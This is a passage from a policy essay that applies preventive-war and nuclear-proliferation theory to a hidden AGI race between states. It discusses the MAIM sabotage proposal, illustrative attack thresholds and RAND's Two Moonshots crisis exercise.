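Theorists of preventive war have studied a similar problem with nuclear weapons. A state attacks preventively to stop a rival from becoming stronger, and the traditional explanation is that the rival can't credibly promise not to exploit its strength later. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large, rapid shifts in power come from a government's decision to invest in its military. If everyone can see the investment, the threat of attack deters it, and there is no war. If the investment can stay hidden, a state may hope to finish before its rivals find out, when it would be too late to stop it. Its rivals know this and may attack without conclusive evidence that it is arming.

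In the threshold example, a government attacks as soon as the threat reaches 0.08. Of every 100 rivals it attacks at that point, 8 are hostile and have the decisive capability, so 92 of the attacks are mistakes. If better weapons halve what the government expects to lose by attacking, the threshold falls to 0.04 and 96 of the 100 attacks are mistakes. The less a government expects to lose, the larger the share of these attacks that are mistakes. The invasion of Iraq in 2003 fits this pattern fairly well, since Washington expected an easy victory and went to war over weapons that Iraq had already destroyed.

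*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models how the problem develops over time. One state works on a bomb while another gets imperfect reports of its progress. If they can't agree on a deal, the observer attacks only when the bomb seems imminent. The outcome then depends on luck, since the program may succeed before the observer notices, a false report may set off a crisis, or the observer may attack a program that was nowhere near success. Bas and Coe find that the progress of real nuclear programs, and intelligence estimates of that progress, explain how most such confrontations went.

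They also conclude that better monitoring and measures that delay a state's nuclear program can both encourage it to seek the bomb. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* lists sabotage among the policies that may backfire. An observer who expects to see the last step coming can let the earlier steps pass, which makes it safer for the other state to start.

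An AI program may have no final step for a rival to watch for. A nuclear program, by contrast, has to produce enough uranium or plutonium for a bomb, and seismometers around the world can detect a successful test. The Center for a New American Security's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) warns that the arrival of AGI may be "neither discrete nor observable". In that case, a government following the strategy in Bas and Coe's model would have to choose when to attack more or less arbitrarily. If it attacked early, it might hit a program that posed no danger, and if it waited for a clear sign, the rival might become too strong to stop.

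*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the analogy object that AI is digital and hard to detect, that it has uses throughout the economy, and that private companies do much of the research. Hatz replies that these differences can make the comparison useful, since learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is also a lesson. In Bas and Coe's model, for example, a cautious observer depends heavily on recognizing the last safe moment to act, and hidden AI research would take away that ability.

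*Hedging for Better Bets* reaches a more hopeful result by assuming instead that a declining state doesn't know whether its interests conflict with a rising state's. The limited containment that Yoder described then makes friendly behavior informative enough to prevent war, even when the shift in power is large. Preventive war is rational only if the declining state already knows that the two sides' goals are incompatible.

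The two results are compatible because they concern different situations. Debs and Monteiro assume a conflict of interest and hidden arming, while *Hedging for Better Bets* assumes that intentions are hidden but the observer can see how the rising state behaves. In the AI scenario, both arming and intentions are hidden, so neither result applies directly. An observer who is sure the rival is hostile is in roughly the situation Debs and Monteiro describe. One who isn't sure could still try limited containment, but the rival's friendly behavior would be less reassuring if its most important behavior took place inside a closed data center.

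### Sabotage, attack or neither

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states should deter each other from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage the attempt. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They called the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival trying to gain control through AI would start with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centers only as a last resort.

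The proposal starts from a view of intentions close to Rosato's. According to *Demonstrating Restraint*, Hendrycks and a co-author have since written that states "cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them". In the threshold example, this amounts to setting hostility at or near 1, so only capability matters.

States have sabotaged their rivals' weapons programs before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) mentions American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear program, American cyberattacks on North Korea's, and the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's. None of these attacks started a war, but Iran and North Korea were much weaker than the United States, and the Allies were already at war with Germany. A nuclear power might respond differently if sabotage destroyed its best AI laboratory.

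The same work notes that such a regime is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's program and can sabotage it. The first condition is not met in the AI scenario. A government that doesn't know what model its rival has can't tell when to carry out its threat, or whether the sabotage worked. The rival can't be sure that holding back will prevent sabotage, because nobody can see it holding back.

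In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) object that sabotage could escalate into war. They also argue that laboratories may become very good at resisting cyberattacks and spies. The only remaining threat would then be a missile strike, and they call this "a dangerously unstable situation".

Root's prediction in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) is closer to Hendrycks's. When the United States and China play his game once, each does best by sabotaging the other, regardless of what its rival does. When he adds shared dangers, such as losing control of AI, cooperation becomes possible. Real governments also deal with each other repeatedly, and one that expects retaliation next year has a reason for restraint that the single game leaves out.

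In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND examine the more extreme possibility of a preventive military attack. They ask whether AGI could lead states to go to war, either to secure its advantages for themselves or to deny them to a rival. *Demonstrating Restraint* places Burdette's view of how likely such a war is at the low extreme among writers on the subject, and Hendrycks's at the high extreme.

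Some of this disagreement disappears once each response has its own threshold. The losses below are invented. As before, domination counts as a loss of 100, and each response is assumed to be certain to work.

| Response | Cost | Threshold | Hostility at 0.1 | Hostility at 0.5 | Hostility at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up own research | 2 | 0.02 | If capability is above 0.2 | Always | Always |
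| Covert sabotage | 8 | 0.08 | Never | If above 0.16 | Always |
| Missile strike | 50 | 0.50 | Never | Never | If above 0.5 |

On these numbers, Burdette and Demelash are right that a preventive attack is unlikely, since a government would have to be nearly certain that its rival is hostile and also estimate the rival's capability as high. Hendrycks and his co-authors are also right that sabotage is much easier to justify. Racing is easier to justify than sabotage, and even a fairly trusting government might race.

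Hiding a program also makes it harder to destroy. If a strike has a 50% chance of stopping the program, because the rival may have copied the model to a site nobody has found, the threshold doubles to 1 and no observer would order the strike. An observer would order covert sabotage with the same chance of success only if the threat were above 0.16.

The skeptics have some historical support. In the early 1960s American officials regarded China as hostile, knew that it was building a bomb and considered attacking the program. The United States did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. Israel did bomb Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, but the reactor was a single visible building in a country that could not respond with nuclear weapons.

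Nuclear weapons would also make it hard for AI to give anyone a decisive advantage. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that even superintelligence would struggle to disable every warhead before the victim noticed, and that a failed attempt could leave dozens to fire back. Rendall and colleagues report fears that AI might find submarines and mobile missile launchers, along with James Fearon's answer that countermeasures could defeat these detection methods. Fearon's essay appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). If he is right, a decisive capability stays unlikely however good the hidden model is. An observer who is 90% sure that the model exists, but thinks it would have only a 10% chance of overcoming nuclear deterrence if it did, should put the chance of a decisive capability at 9%.

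Burdette and Demelash find, though, that the odds of preventive attack depend heavily on leaders' beliefs about AGI. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, concludes from their work that people who persuade presidents that AI will transform the world may make war more likely. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, doesn't think this settles the argument for keeping leaders uninformed, and an uninformed president could hardly prepare for AI's effects. But if Washington comes to believe that the first country to build superintelligence will rule the world, Beijing will probably hear about it.

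RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* observes that not knowing what AGI can do might make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, or might discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger of unknown size. The thresholds above suggest that the effect depends on how much a leader stands to lose by acting. An unsure leader will usually fund more research but not start a nuclear crisis.

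Two alternatives are meant to make the observer's judgment matter less. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, prefers mutual restraint, assurance and resilience to threats of attack. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States prepare to survive the transition whatever course AI takes, by strengthening its AI industry against disruption and learning to counter new AI weapons quickly. In the example, resilience lowers the loss from a rival's success. If that loss fell from 100 to 25, sabotage costing 8 would make sense only above a threat of 0.32, so a government that put hostility at 0.5 would never order it. Resilience is the most attractive of the proposals for a government that can't see what its rival has, because it works without a correct estimate of either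 capability or intention. But it offers little protection if the rival's advantage is decisive.

### The Two Moonshots exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of Two Moonshots, a RAND exercise that put participants in a crisis much like this one. Led by a simulated national security adviser, they had to recommend a course of action to the president. In the first turn, US intelligence reported that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on a program to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company asked for government support because, it said, its own model had reached AGI.

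Participants immediately had to decide how much to believe these technical claims, and they wanted the government to be able to check them faster. But their advice depended most on what they thought AGI would do for whoever got it first. Those who expected a lasting first-mover advantage favored more aggressive responses, even if these could destabilize relations with China and would require bypassing normal government procedures. Participants who worried more about AI's danger to humanity than about falling behind were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with Beijing.

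As in the threshold example, people with different prior beliefs gave different advice based on the same intelligence report. But here they disagreed about the technology, not about China. A spy in Beijing could not have settled the question, because Chinese leaders wouldn't have known the answer either.

The exercise is weaker evidence about how people judge intentions. The intelligence report told participants what Beijing had decided to build, which is in doubt in the AI scenario. In a RAND newsletter, Girven describes the exercises as part of "a growing empirical base" on how people reason about AI policy. But six guided discussions are a small base, and advisers in a game don't have to live with a war they recommend. *Superpowers and AGI* urges Washington to hold an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI.

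### Complacency and shock

A hidden model could also cause no alarm, because officials might judge from the rival's modest releases that it is a year behind and turn to other problems. IAPS considers whether an unexpected jump in capability could catch China unawares, but thinks this would be surprising given how steadily AI has progressed. OpenAI's pretraining sped up suddenly and outsiders learned of it only months later, which makes such a surprise easier to imagine.

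Complacency is especially likely if agencies count what they can see. An agency that judges China by its limited supply of chips may put the chance of a decisive capability at 0.1. Even an official who puts the chance of hostility at 0.5 would then do nothing, because the threat, the product of the two, is only 0.05. The agency might be right, since chips still matter a lot. But if better methods had made up for the missing chips, its count would reassure the officials most open to persuasion.

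Experts at a workshop held by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) argued that benchmark scores are a poor guide to strategic risk. They suggested watching for systems that can automate large parts of research, work on their own for long periods, or change military outcomes. This is better advice than counting chips, but a foreign agency can't easily follow it when the rival hasn't released the system that automates research. *Superpowers and AGI* recommends tracking both the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier systems, which would at least give analysts two imperfect measures to check against each other.

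A dramatic demonstration could end the complacency suddenly. Suppose the rival's AI disabled a well-defended military network in front of witnesses, and analysts raised the chance of a decisive capability from 0.6 to 0.9. An observer who put hostility at 0.1, and who would not have acted anywhere in the old range, would now see a threat of 0.09 and act, even if their estimate of hostility had not changed. Presidents and agencies would probably react together, because a public demonstration would be vivid enough to move a president and would also give analysts concrete evidence. The selective attention thesis would then no longer yield a distinctive prediction.

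The demonstration might come from a private company rather than the rival government. After AlphaGo, Chinese military researchers treated DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power, according to a study cited in *Demonstrating Restraint*.

Sarah Kreps argues in her essay for the RAND collection that faster progress toward AGI could stabilize relations between the great powers by bringing clarity. A demonstration would end some arguments about what a rival has, but observers may infer too much from a spectacular success, as American agencies did after Sputnik.
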